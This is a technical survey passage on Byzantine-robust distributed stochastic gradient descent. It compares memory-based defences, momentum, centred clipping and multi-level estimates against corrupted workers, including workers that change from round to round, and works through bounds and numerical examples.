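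These figures assume that every round counts equally towards the final answer. Over 100 rounds, a corrupted worker can hide a total offset of about 31.6, and it can add all of this in the last ten rounds, at 3.16 per round. With η = ½, earlier rounds soon have little effect on the guess, which ends up about 0.316 from θ, as if the server had kept no records. A step size of 1/t avoids this because it makes the guess the plain average of all readings so far. Methods with memory therefore also use small steps, or return an average of the parameters they visited.

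In most problems the gradient changes as the parameters change, so a worker's average has no fixed value to converge to. But all honest workers compute gradients at the same parameters, so the server can compare their histories.

### Alistarh and colleagues' tests on running sums

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turned this idea into an algorithm for convex losses. They assume that the noise in an honest worker's gradient has length at most V and fewer than half the workers are corrupt. The server keeps the parameter within distance D of its starting point w_1.

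For each worker i, which sends the gradient g_{i,k} in round k, the server keeps two running totals:

B_i = Σ g_{i,k} and A_i = Σ g_{i,k}·(w_k − w_1).

An honest worker's total noise is a martingale, meaning that each new term has mean zero whatever happened before. Because the terms are also bounded, the noise after T rounds is at most of order V√T in B_i and DV√T in A_i, ignoring logarithmic factors. The server finds a typical value of each total, roughly a median over the workers, and permanently excludes any worker whose total is further from it than these limits allow. It also excludes any worker whose latest gradient is too far from a typical one, then takes a step using the remaining workers' gradients.

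The second total, A_i, is needed because a corrupted worker can easily evade a test that uses only B_i. The worker could push the parameter up whenever it is above w_1 and down whenever it is below. Each of these errors pushes the parameter away from w_1, but they can cancel in B_i. They add up in A_i because they all have the same sign there.

Together the two totals measure exactly the harm that matters in the convergence proof. Worker i's contribution to the excess risk comes from

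Σ (g_{i,k} − ∇F(w_k))·(w_k − w*).

Since w_k − w* = (w_k − w_1) + (w_1 − w*), this sum is the error in A_i plus the error in B_i multiplied by the fixed vector w_1 − w*. A corrupted worker that passes both tests can therefore do harm of order DV√T at most. A worker that fails a test had passed until then, so its earlier harm is also limited, and the server doesn't have to restart training. Adding up the harm from δn corrupted workers and dividing by the nT messages gives a bound of order δDV/√T.

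If the gradient of F changes by at most β per unit of distance, the average of the parameters has an excess risk of at most order

βD²/T + DV/√(nT) + δDV/√T,

again ignoring logarithms. The first two terms are the usual ones for n honest workers. All three go to zero, so there is no error floor. The corruption term is no larger than the sampling term as long as δ is at most 1/√n, or a tenth for 100 workers. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the last two terms by more than logarithmic factors.

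This method can require far fewer gradients than a memoryless one. With 100 workers, δ = 0.1, a target excess risk of 0.01, and β = D = V = 1, each of the three terms requires about 100 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each worker computes one gradient per round, so the total is about 300 gradients per worker. In a simple memoryless method, each worker would average about 10,000 gradients per round for at least 100 rounds, for a total of at least about a million.

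The assumption that noise never exceeds V is strong, and even Gaussian noise violates it. The method also depends on convexity. When its developers later tried it on a neural network, they found a simple attack that made the method exclude most of the honest workers, diverge, or settle on a very poor model.

### Allen-Zhu and colleagues' two windows

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, developed a version for losses that aren't convex, which they call SafeguardSGD. It keeps the assumption of bounded noise and also requires the loss's curvature to change gradually. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short window of rounds and a long one, starting again from zero at the end of each window. In every round it does the following:

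1. For each window, it finds a worker whose sum is close to the sums of more than half the workers.
2. It excludes any worker whose sum is too far from that one. The permitted distance grows like the square root of the window's length.
3. It averages the gradients of the remaining workers and takes a step, adding a little random noise.

Over T rounds, an honest worker's sum deviates by an amount proportional to √T, while a constant bias shifts the sum by an amount proportional to T. If the limit were four times the typical spread of honest sums, a bias of 0.3 standard deviations would exceed it after about 180 rounds, and a bias of 3.16 standard deviations would exceed it after two.

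To see where the convergence rate comes from, take β = V = 1, ignore logarithms, and let C = δ² + 1/n. The short window lasts about 1/η steps. If the gradient has length g during that time, ordinary descent lowers the loss by about g². The errors of the workers still in use add up to a vector of length at most about √(C/η), which moves the parameter by at most about √(ηC) and costs at most about ηC of that progress. Training therefore keeps improving until g² is about ηC. To reach a gradient of length e, the server sets η to about e²/C. Each window then lowers the loss by about e², so the number of windows needed is of order 1/e², and the number of rounds is of order

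(δ² + 1/n)/e⁴.

With 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and e = 0.1, this is about 200 rounds, compared with 10,000 for a single honest worker. One window is enough for this result. The long window and the random noise also let the algorithm escape saddle points, where the gradient is small but the loss still falls in some direction. Guaranteeing that escape takes d times as many rounds in d dimensions.

The server can also readmit every worker at the end of each long window, which lets it again use machines that failed temporarily. The analysis still holds because it only compares workers within a window.

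Allen-Zhu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, show how much difference memory made. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of which were corrupt. Using only the honest workers gave 91.7 per cent accuracy. Under Baruch and others' attack, with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy fell to about 22 per cent with Krum and two kinds of median, but stayed at about 92 per cent with SafeguardSGD, which uses memory.

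They also designed an attack against their own method, in which corrupted workers sent the negative of the gradient, scaled down. At a scale of 0.6, the server excluded no workers and accuracy fell to 89.3 per cent. At 0.7, it began to exclude the attackers and the damage disappeared. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the milder attack did more damage, and accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 68 per cent under several of the other attacks. Setting the limits required a trial run on a worker known to be honest, which the threat model does not otherwise provide.

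### Worker momentum and centred clipping

Excluding workers is risky if the limits are wrong. Karimireddy and colleagues' method never decides who is corrupt. Instead, each honest worker smooths its own gradients before sending them. Worker i keeps a vector u_i, called its momentum, and updates it in each round by

u_i ← (1 − a)u_i + a g_i,

where g_i is its new gradient and a is a small weight. It sends u_i to the server, which applies a robust aggregation rule and takes a step with the result. A corrupted worker may still send anything.

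The momentum averages roughly the last 1/a gradients, with more weight on recent ones. If the parameter barely moves during that time, the noise in u_i has a variance of about aσ²/2. In the running example with a = 0.01, its standard deviation is about 0.07 instead of 1. A corrupted worker can then hide an offset of only about 0.22 in each round, which moves the mean by 0.022. The aggregation rule needs no memory, because each honest worker's message includes its past gradients.

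A smaller weight a reduces the noise but makes u_i depend more on gradients from old parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set a in proportion to the step size. Both shrink as the planned number of rounds grows, which leaves less noise to hide corrupted messages.

For aggregation they propose centred clipping. The server starts from a centre v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

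v + (1/n) Σ (u_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖u_i − v‖).

The server leaves messages within τ of the centre unchanged and pulls the rest back to distance τ. If a fraction δ of the workers are corrupted, they can then move the result by at most δτ. A smaller τ reduces their influence but also clips honest messages, which causes an error of order ρ²/τ if the centre is good. The two errors balance at τ = ρ/√δ, where each is of order ρ√δ.

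The server therefore has to know roughly how much the honest messages vary. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, exclude centred clipping from their main guarantee for this reason. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, however, accuracy hardly changed as τ varied from 0.1 to 1,000. Their proof covers at most 10 per cent corruption, with a constant of c = 4,000. At δ = 0.1, it allows an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest messages, so it shows how the error scales but gives little indication of its actual size. They say they did not try to optimise the constants.

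With any rule that meets their definition, worker momentum brings the average squared length of the gradient down to order

σ√((1/n + δ)/T),

where the constant depends on the smoothness of the loss and the starting point. This also has no floor, and the noise only has to have bounded variance. That weaker assumption is why δ appears here where Allen-Zhu and colleagues have δ². If noise can't exceed V, a corrupted worker can't credibly deviate by much more than V, and the mean shifts by about δV. If only the variance is bounded, the shift is the familiar σ√δ.

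| Method | Loss | Honest noise | Goal | Rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sums | Convex | Never longer than V | Excess risk e | 1/e + (1/n + δ²)/e² |
| Two windows | Any smooth loss | Never longer than V | Gradient of length e | (1/n + δ²)/e⁴ |
| Worker momentum | Any smooth loss | Variance at most σ² | Gradient of length e | (1/n + δ)/e⁴ |

For 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and e = 0.1, worker momentum needs about 1,100 rounds, compared with 200 for the two windows.

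Karimireddy and colleagues' 2021 experiments also used small image classifiers. With 25 workers training on CIFAR-10, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule they tried. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and under the time-coupled attacks it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) refines worker momentum by applying the smoothing twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance when a is small. Windows can still have an advantage against a weak but persistent attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) compares the methods in a small test with one malicious client. SafeguardSGD, with windows of 10 and 30 rounds, excluded the client within three rounds when the attack was obvious. When the client sent flipped gradients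 of moderate strength, Krum still selected them in about 35 per cent of rounds. Centred clipping never clipped the client's messages once the attack was mild enough for them to fall within τ.

### When honest workers have different data

All three guarantees assume that honest workers draw from the same distribution, which is usually false when phones or hospitals train a model together. Suppose that in the running example each honest worker's instrument has its own constant offset, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the goal is to find the average over the honest workers. After 100 rounds the noise in a worker's average has fallen to 0.1, but the offsets have not shrunk. A corrupted worker can report values with an offset of 1.58 in every round, which shifts the mean by 0.158. Its record will be as consistent as the honest workers' records, so checking for consistency won't identify it.

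Shi and colleagues worked out how well any method of this type can do. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their mean. They show that the error has two parts. One is a floor of order ζ√q on the length of the gradient, where q is the aggregation rule's coefficient from the table above. The other part vanishes with more rounds. For losses that aren't convex, reducing it to e takes at least about

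(q + 1/((1 − δ)n))σ²/e⁴ + 1/e²

rounds, leaving out factors for the smoothness of the loss and the starting point. The noise σ affects how long training takes but not where it ends up.

They also give methods that nearly reach these limits by combining worker-level averaging with Nesterov's acceleration, a faster form of gradient descent. For non-convex losses, the guarantees match the limits up to constants and one logarithmic factor. For strongly convex losses, the guarantees have extra factors that depend on the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, so the limits there are less settled than they imply by calling the methods optimal.

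The floor of ζ√q also applies only to the worst rule with a given coefficient, so a particular rule may do better. But Shi and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that no rule that ignores workers' identities can get below order ζ√δ.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate the two sources of error most clearly. Without momentum, the squared gradient has a floor of order q(σ² + ζ²), which worker momentum lowers to qζ². They prove that neither floor can be improved for the class of rules as a whole. They also allow the differences between workers to grow with the gradient, up to ζ² + B²‖∇F‖². The floor then becomes qζ²/(1 − qB²), and the guarantee requires qB² well below 1. At δ = 0.1, the coefficients in the table rule out B² above about 0.15 for Krum and 1.2 for the trimmed mean.

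Their experiments fit this. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits on 17 workers, at first with no attackers. Momentum brought the robust rules close to the accuracy of plain averaging when the workers had similar data but very noisy gradients. It made almost no difference when they had very different data and little noise, and a clear gap remained. With four corrupted workers, large noise and very different data, momentum helped under every attack but never closed the gap.

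Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the floor either. Malinovsky and colleagues apply worker momentum to Muon, a recent optimiser that adjusts the momentum of each weight matrix so that no direction dominates the update. In simulated attacks on image classifiers and a 38-million-parameter language model, their method did better than the versions of stochastic gradient descent they tested, but its guarantee still has a term that depends on how much the workers' data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) finds the same kind of floor for losses whose curvature may grow with the gradient.

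An operator who owns all the data can avoid the problem by shuffling it among the workers, which makes ζ close to zero. In federated learning, where the data stays with the phones or hospitals that collected it, the server can't do this.

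## When the corrupted workers change from round to round

The methods in the previous section that have no error floor all rely on each worker's record. If the adversary can corrupt different workers each round, a worker that has always been honest may be corrupt in the current round, so its record no longer shows whether to trust it. Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound for memoryless methods then applies to every method.

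### The lower bound

The bound covers any method whose output stays the same when the workers' names are reshuffled in every round. Every memoryless method meets this condition. So do some methods with memory, such as one that averages the server's own past updates.

Suppose such a method runs for T rounds, and the number of corrupted workers satisfies

δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T).

Then the method's expected excess risk is at least of order δσ²/m for some strongly convex loss with constant m. For δ = 0.1, the condition requires 317 workers if training lasts 1,000 rounds and 593 if it lasts a million.

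The proof compares two worlds in which the server receives the same messages. Let p = δ/6.

In the noise world, every worker is honest. A worker's gradient is mw − σ/√p with probability p, and mw otherwise, so the average gradient is mw − σ√p. The expected loss is therefore (m/2)w² − Gw with G = σ√p, and its minimum is at w = G/m. The variance of the gradient is σ²(1 − p), which is within the allowed σ².

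In the attack world, the expected loss is (m/2)w², which has its minimum at 0, and every honest gradient is exactly mw. Each round, the adversary draws a random number with the same distribution as the number of large gradients in the noise world. It then has that many corrupted workers send mw − σ/√p.

This imitation fails only if the number of workers drawn exceeds the budget of δn. The average number drawn is pn, a sixth of the budget. By a Chernoff bound, the condition on δn keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below 1/(2T) in each round, and therefore below 1/2 over the whole run. So with probability at least 1/2, the server receives the same messages in both worlds, apart from the names, and the method returns the same w.

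The excess risk of that w is (m/2)(w − G/m)² in the noise world and (m/2)w² in the attack world. These add up to at least G²/(4m), whatever w is. Since the messages coincide at least half the time, the expected excess risk in one of the worlds is at least

G²/(16m) = pσ²/(16m) = δσ²/(96m).

(The appendix of the paper gives δσ²/(6m). That is m times the squared distance between the two minima, which is larger than the excess risk the argument can guarantee. The appendix also reverses an inequality in the step about the budget. Neither slip changes the order of the bound.)

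With very many workers, the share of large gradients hardly varies, so p can be almost as large as δ and the messages coincide almost every time. For σ = m = 1 and δ = 0.1, the minima are then 0.316 apart. The learner's best choice is the point halfway between them, which has an excess risk of 0.0125 in both worlds.

### Why it covers every method

If the corrupted workers stay the same, a server can tell the worlds apart by checking which workers send the large gradients. An adversary that can change workers can prevent this by choosing the senders at random each round, because the workers that draw a large gradient in the noise world are also a new random group each round. The messages and their senders then have the same distribution in both worlds, so no amount of memory or computing power helps. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that convergence is impossible if a different group may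 be corrupt in each round.

The adversary in this argument can choose the whole schedule of senders in advance, without seeing any data or following the training. The argument also works without an adversary. If each message independently goes wrong with probability δ, for example because of faulty hardware, the match is exact, and the condition on the number of workers is no longer necessary because there is no cap on the number of bad messages in a round.

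The running example has only ten workers, too few for the theorem, but a similar construction works. Suppose every honest reading is either 4 or 6. If the chance of a 6 is 0.59, θ is 5.18, and if the chance is 0.41, θ is 4.82. The variance is about 0.97 in both cases. When θ is 5.18, ten readings contain 5.9 sixes on average, compared with 5 for ten fair coin flips. By changing at most one 6 to a 4 in each round, the adversary can give the number of sixes exactly the distribution it would have with fair flips. When θ is 4.82, the adversary changes at most one 4 to a 6 instead. If it picks at random which 6 or 4 to change, the server receives readings distributed like ten fair coin flips per round in both cases, however long training runs. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.18 in one of the two cases, an excess risk of about 0.016.

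Karimireddy and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed group on practical grounds. An operator can register all the participants in advance, which prevents a corrupted worker from posing as another worker or as several. Registration doesn't help if an attacker breaks into a registered machine during training, or if an honest machine develops a fault.

### Back to the limit for a single dataset

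For a strongly convex loss and exact fitting, Sever's guarantee for a dataset corrupted once is an excess risk of order εσ²/m. The floor for changing workers has the same form, with δ in place of ε. (With many parameters the two are not quite equal, because σ² is the variance in one direction for Sever and the total over all parameters here.)

When the corrupted workers change from round to round, the server can't use a worker's earlier messages to judge whether its current one is clean. A fixed dataset poses the same problem, because each sample supplies a single data point and the learner has no other evidence of whether that point is clean. Over T rounds, the server in effect receives a dataset of nT samples, a fraction δ of which are corrupt, and the error due to corruption doesn't shrink as such a dataset grows.

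A memoryless method comes within a factor of β/m of this lower bound, where β is the smoothness constant. If the aggregation rule is accurate to within order σ√δ in every round, the earlier calculation for inexact gradients puts the final parameter within order σ√δ/m of the minimum, so the excess risk is at most of order βδσ²/m². The factor β/m is 1 in the running example but can be large for losses that curve much more sharply in some directions than in others.

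Averaging b gradients per message still lowers the floor, to δσ²/(bm), but only if no worker switches between honest and corrupt while computing them. The reduction therefore depends on how many gradients a worker can compute before the adversary can change which workers are corrupt.

### Choosing the group before or after seeing the gradients

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, analyse a memoryless method, in which the server filters each round's gradients without using information from earlier rounds. The method tolerates corruption of up to a quarter of the workers. They write that it also withstands a "mobile" adversary, which may use everything it has learned to choose a new group of workers to corrupt in each round, provided it chooses before it sees that round's gradients.

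The proof requires the honest gradients to be independent of one another, and an adversary that sees the gradients before choosing which workers to corrupt can break this independence. Suppose ten workers measure the same quantity with independent Gaussian noise, and the adversary corrupts the worker with the lowest reading. The nine remaining readings are then too high by an average of 0.17 standard deviations of the noise, even before the corrupted worker sends anything.

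The condition may serve only to simplify the proof. All the workers could compute honest gradients before the adversary acts, and those gradients would be independent. An adversary that then picks which ones to replace is using strong contamination, which robust mean estimation can handle with only a constant-factor loss. The condition also doesn't remove the floor, because the adversary in the lower bound can choose all its groups before training.

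Data and Diggavi's guarantee also needs many workers. If δ is at most ¼ − s, the probability that it fails at some point in T rounds is at most

T · exp(−s²(1 − δ)n/16).

With δ = 0.1, s = 0.15 and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.3 per cent for 10,000 workers, but for 1,000 workers it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The remaining error comes partly from gradient noise and partly from differences between the workers' datasets. Larger batches reduce only the noise.

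The mobile adversary is also not allowed to alter the data that workers store. If it were, it could corrupt every dataset within ten rounds by taking over a new tenth of the workers in each round, and the data would stay corrupted after the adversary moved on.

### How switching turns memory against the learner

Worker momentum has the same weakness, because each worker also stores its own momentum. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) gives an example with three workers, only one of which is corrupt at any time.

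Let the momentum weight be a = 0.01, so that each worker averages roughly its last 100 gradients. The adversary takes over the workers in turn, for about 33 rounds each. At the start of a turn, it uses one very large false gradient to shift the worker's momentum by a chosen vector v. For the rest of the turn, it adds v to each gradient to maintain the shift. The worker then behaves honestly, but its momentum still contains the false gradients, and the shift fades by only 1 per cent per round. When the worker's next turn begins, after 67 honest rounds, the shift is still about 0.51v.

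Once each worker has had a turn being corrupted, all three momentum vectors are shifted in the same direction by between 0.51v and v. No aggregation rule can correct this, because no unshifted message is left. The adversary can make v, and therefore the error, as large as it likes. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the shift never falls below 0.48v for any weight up to 1/6. With the usual weight of near 1/√T, the attack takes about 3√T switches, or 3,000 in a million rounds.

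A memoryless server would do better here. Two of the three raw gradients are honest in every round, so in each coordinate the median of all three stays within the range of the two honest values. Memory can therefore make a bounded error unbounded when the corrupted group changes.

Dorfman and colleagues also simulated the attack on a loss with two parameters, over 3,000 rounds. When the identity of the corrupted worker changed, the error levelled off at a higher value for larger v, with all three momentum weights they tried. They saw no such relationship when the same worker was corrupted throughout.

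Methods that exclude workers have a different problem when the adversary switches to different workers, since the excluded ones may be honest from then on. Alistarh and colleagues' running-sum method excludes a worker permanently once it fails a test, so the server may lose another worker with each switch. Sever has the same difficulty when the good set changes.

SafeguardSGD doesn't lose workers permanently if it readmits all of them after each long window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that honest and corrupted workers can then swap roles between windows, though the proof doesn't cover swaps within a window. In their test, the server readmitted everyone every six passes through the data, and accuracy held up under the attack by Baruch and others. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that memoryless rules are in one sense stronger, since they only need a limit on how many workers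 are corrupted in each round.

### A gradient estimate with a short memory

An adversary may also change which workers it corrupts only occasionally, rather than never or every round. Dorfman and colleagues' method for this case, DynaBRO, reduces the bias of the aggregated gradient without using messages from earlier rounds.

If every worker averaged T gradients in every round, the bias would fall to about σ√(δ/T), but each worker would have to compute T² gradients in total. Multi-level Monte Carlo, a technique that originally served to simulate random processes, gets nearly the same bias much more cheaply. In each round:

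1. The server draws a level J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients at the current parameter.
3. The server applies a robust aggregation rule three times: to single gradients from each worker, to averages of 2^(J−1) gradients, and to averages of 2^J gradients. Call the results ĝ₀, ĝ_{J−1} and ĝ_J.
4. It takes a step with ĝ₀ + 2^J(ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1}). If 2^J is larger than T, it uses ĝ₀ alone.

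The factor 2^J exactly cancels the probability 2^(−J) of drawing that level. On average, the estimate is therefore

ĝ₀ + (ĝ₁ − ĝ₀) + (ĝ₂ − ĝ₁) + …,

in which everything cancels except the last term, the aggregate of averages of about T gradients. Suppose that in the running example the adversary biases the aggregate by 0.316/√b when workers average b gradients, and let T = 1,024.

| Level J | Probability | Gradients per worker | Bias of ĝ_J | Average correction at this level |
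|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.224 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.158 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 0.112 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 0.0099 | −4.19 |

The corrections at all ten levels, weighted by their probabilities, reduce the bias from 0.316 to 0.0099. A worker computes at most about 16 gradients per round on average, instead of 1,024. But the estimate is noisier, with a variance that grows like log T, because the server occasionally makes a very large correction. Unlike a constant bias, this noise averages out over many rounds.

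The method's main advantage against switching is how little history it depends on. Dorfman and colleagues compare it with the other methods, and the last column here applies their formulas to a run of a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| Method | History it depends on | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Running sums | T | 1,000,000 |
| Two windows | T^(5/8) | 5,600 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 1,000 |
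| Multi-level estimate | log T, on average | 20 |

If the corrupted group changes only between rounds, even at every round, the multi-level estimate is as good as with a fixed group. This is consistent with the lower bound, where a round is one gradient per worker. In a DynaBRO round, each worker computes at least two gradients, and occasionally about T, and the corrupted group would have to stay fixed until the workers had computed them all.

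### The fail-safe filter

If a round has 1,024 gradients per worker and the adversary switches between workers during the round until it has corrupted all ten, every worker's average contains some false gradients. The aggregate ĝ_J could then be anything, and the server would multiply the error by 1,024.

DynaBRO therefore checks the size of each correction. If every honest gradient is within V of the true one and the group stays the same, then ĝ_J and ĝ_{J−1} are both close to the true gradient, and the distance between them is very likely to be at most of order

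V√((δ + 1/n)/2^J),

times a logarithmic factor. When the distance is larger than this, the server drops the correction and uses only ĝ₀. That estimate relies on a single gradient from each worker, so at most a fraction δ of its inputs are corrupt.

The filter doesn't detect every switch, because a correction just under the limit passes. The error in that round is then about as large as it would be without the multi-level estimate, up to logarithmic factors, but the filter keeps it from being any larger. In rounds without a switch, the filter rejects a correction with probability at most 1/(2nT), which adds almost nothing to the error.

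Without the bound V on the noise, an honest worker's occasional huge gradient could look like a switch.

### How many switches are harmless

Let S be the number of rounds during which the group changes. Using an aggregation rule with a squared error of order δ, DynaBRO brings the average squared length of the gradient down to order

V√((δ + 1/n)/T) + V²(δ + 1/n)S/T,

leaving out logarithms, the smoothness of the loss and the starting point. The first term is the rate for a fixed group. The second is the cost of switching, and it stays below the first until S reaches about √(T/(δ + 1/n)). Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to S. For 100 workers, δ = 0.1, V = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives:

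| Rounds with a switch | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

The error goes to zero as long as the share of rounds with a switch goes to zero. If every round contains a switch, the squared gradient stays at order δ. For a strongly convex loss, this matches the lower bound.

Dorfman and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require δ or the smoothness of the loss as inputs. It averages all the messages near a typical one and adjusts its step size automatically. For a fixed group, its rate depends on δ² instead of δ, as SafeguardSGD's does. But each switch does more harm, and the number of switches it can tolerate without slowing down falls to about √((δ² + 1/n)T), or 14 in the example above. They leave open whether any method that adapts in this way must be more vulnerable to switching.

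### Tests with switching workers

Dorfman and colleagues gave every method the same total number of gradients. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 17 workers, 8 of which were corrupt and sent gradients with the sign flipped. A new random group of 8 took over every K rounds. The multi-level method's accuracy stayed about the same for every K from 5 upwards. Momentum that averages about 100 gradients failed at K = 100, while momentum that averages about 10 still worked well at K = 20. In both cases, momentum broke down roughly when K fell to the number of gradients it averaged.

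In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each worker could become corrupt at random in any round and then stayed corrupt for a fixed number of rounds. Momentum did slightly better than the multi-level method when corruption was rare and lasted only 10 rounds. When corruption was more frequent or lasted longer, the multi-level method did much better than both momentum and plain stochastic gradient descent. In some of those rounds, more than half the workers were corrupt, which the theory does not cover. The experiments left out the fail-safe filter, so they don't show how well it works.

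The theory assumes that all workers draw from the same distribution, and Dorfman and colleagues say that applying the method directly to workers with different data gives suboptimal bounds. They also ask whether a similar filter could protect momentum. Some later work still assumes a fixed group of corrupted workers. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* divides the workers once into an honest set and a Byzantine set. Its method relies on momentum, so the three-worker attack would probably work against it too.

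### Sampling clients

In federated learning, the set of corrupted workers can change from round to round even if the adversary does nothing to change it. A server training on a million phones may request gradients from only 100 of them in each round. If the same tenth of the phones is corrupt throughout, about 10 of the 100 messages are corrupt in each round, but they come from different phones.

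Whether the server can use its records depends on how often the same client takes part. With N clients, s of them sampled per round and T rounds, each client takes part about sT/N times. With a million phones, 100 sampled per round and 10,000 rounds, each phone takes part about once. The server then cannot average a phone's messages over rounds, so the floor is the one for a changing group, even though the threat model specifies a fixed group. With 1,000 clients instead, each takes part about 1,000 times. In the running example, averaging those messages would reduce the shift that corrupted clients can hide from 0.316 to 0.01. In most training problems the gain would be smaller, because a client's earlier gradients were computed at old parameters.

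Small samples of clients have the same problem as small mini-batches. If the server samples 10 clients from a large population in which a tenth are corrupt, at least half of the sample will be corrupt in about 16 of every 10,000 rounds. An ordinary robust aggregation rule gives no protection in those rounds.

In 2024, Dorfman and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers on changing groups of corrupted workers, both about client sampling. By their account, a 2021 paper by Data and Diggavi proved convergence only down to an error proportional to the gradient noise. A 2023 paper by Malinovsky and others improved on this with a method that clips differences between gradients and can tolerate some rounds in which most clients are corrupted. But it minimises the average loss over a fixed training set, and its guarantee doesn't extend to the expected loss on new data.

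## Limits on the total number or size of corrupted steps

In distributed training, the server can compare a few corrupted messages with the many honest ones that arrive in the same round. A learner that receives only one gradient per step has no others from that step to compare it with. Guarantees for such a learner therefore assume a limit on either the number of corrupted steps or the total size of the changes over the whole run. Within that limit, the adversary chooses when to corrupt the gradients.

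### How clipping caps the harm

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* covers an adversary that sees each clean gradient and may replace up to q of the T gradients in a run. The learner uses centred clipping around zero, which shortens any gradient longer than τ to length τ. The step size decreases linearly from η to η/T, and the learner returns the last parameter.

A replacement can have any length, but after clipping it is at most τ long, and so is the clean gradient it replaced. Each replacement therefore changes the clipped gradient by at most 2τ, and all q together by at most 2τq.

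A low τ also shortens clean gradients that happen to be long, which biases the clean steps. If the noise has total variance σ² over all parameters, this bias is at most 2σ²/τ per step, or 2σ²T/τ over the run. This bound equals the bound on the total error from corrupted steps when τ = σ√(T/q). With q = εT, that gives τ = σ/√ε, and each source of error averages at most 2σ√ε per step.

In the running example with ε = 0.1, the clipping level is 3.16, the distance at which planted readings can still pass for noise. Suppose the adversary replaces every tenth gradient with an enormous one that pushes the guess w up. Clipping cuts its length to 3.16. If the steps are small, w settles about 0.35 above θ, where the upward push of 0.1 × 3.16 balances the clean gradients' pull of 0.9(w − θ).

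### The bound for q replacements

Suppose the loss is convex, its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the learner starts within R of the best parameter. The learner sets τ to σ√(T/(q + ℓ)) or 4βR, whichever is larger, where ℓ is the logarithm of 8 divided by the failure probability it will accept. The minimum of 4βR keeps the true gradient below the clipping level. Except with that probability, the excess risk of the last parameter is at most

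1024βR²(q + ℓ)/T + 256σR√((q + ℓ)/T).

At 99 per cent confidence, ℓ is about 6.7, so raising q from 0 to 7 only roughly doubles q + ℓ. As T grows, the bound goes to zero if q stays fixed, but levels off at order βR²ε + σR√ε if q = εT. For small ε, the σR√ε term is larger. It is roughly the average gradient error, of order σ√ε, multiplied by the distance to the best parameter. The learner isn't confined to a region, so the proof also has to show that it always stays within 2R of the best parameter. The steps are small enough that all q replacements together add only about R²/16 to the squared distance.

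The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. Smoothness alone implies that the excess risk at the starting point is below βR²/2, so the bound improves on not training at all only if fewer than about one step in 2,000 is corrupt.

The same work proves that no method can avoid an error of order σR√ε. The proof resembles the one for a single dataset. It uses two losses, with minima at R and −R, whose clean gradients are the same except for a rare kind that appears with probability q/(2T). The adversary replaces these rare gradients with ordinary ones. On average only q/2 of them appear, so at least half the time its budget is enough to replace them all, and the two losses then look identical. On at least one of them, any method therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.18σR√ε (or βR²/2, if that is smaller) with probability at least a quarter.

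The βR²ε term has no matching lower bound and is probably avoidable. If the gradients had no noise, a learner could request each one 2q + 1 times and use the majority answer. That would leave about 1/(2ε) reliable steps, enough for Nesterov's accelerated method to reach an excess risk of order βR²ε².

Gao and colleagues showed that the best possible excess risk for a dataset corrupted once is of order Dσ√ε. The clipping bound has the same form, but its σ² is the total variance, whereas theirs is the variance in any one direction. If the noise is spread evenly over 1,000 parameters, the total variance is 1,000 times larger than the variance in any one direction, so the clipping bound is about 32 times larger than theirs for the same data. But clipping needs only one gradient per step, while their learner computes and filters the gradients of the whole dataset each time.

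If the noise has infinite variance but a finite moment of order p, with p between 1 and 2, ε^((p−1)/p) replaces √ε. For p = 1.5 and ε = 0.001, this increases the value from about 0.032 to 0.1.

The learner must have q, σ, β and R to set the clipping level. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) instead adjusts the level during the run. It assumes that clean gradients are never longer than G and that the adversary changes at most k of them by more than G. At most k of the received gradients can then be longer than 2G, so if more than k exceed the current threshold, that threshold must be below 2G.

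### Limits on total size

Another kind of budget lets the adversary alter every step but limits the total size of the changes. If it adds an error e_t to the gradient at step t, the usual limit is

√(‖e_1‖² + … + ‖e_T‖²) ≤ C.

Because the limit applies to squared errors, the adversary can shift the average gradient more with many small errors than with a few large ones. For T = 10,000 and C = 100, 100 errors of size 10 shift the average gradient by 0.1, while an error of size 1 at every step shifts it by 1.

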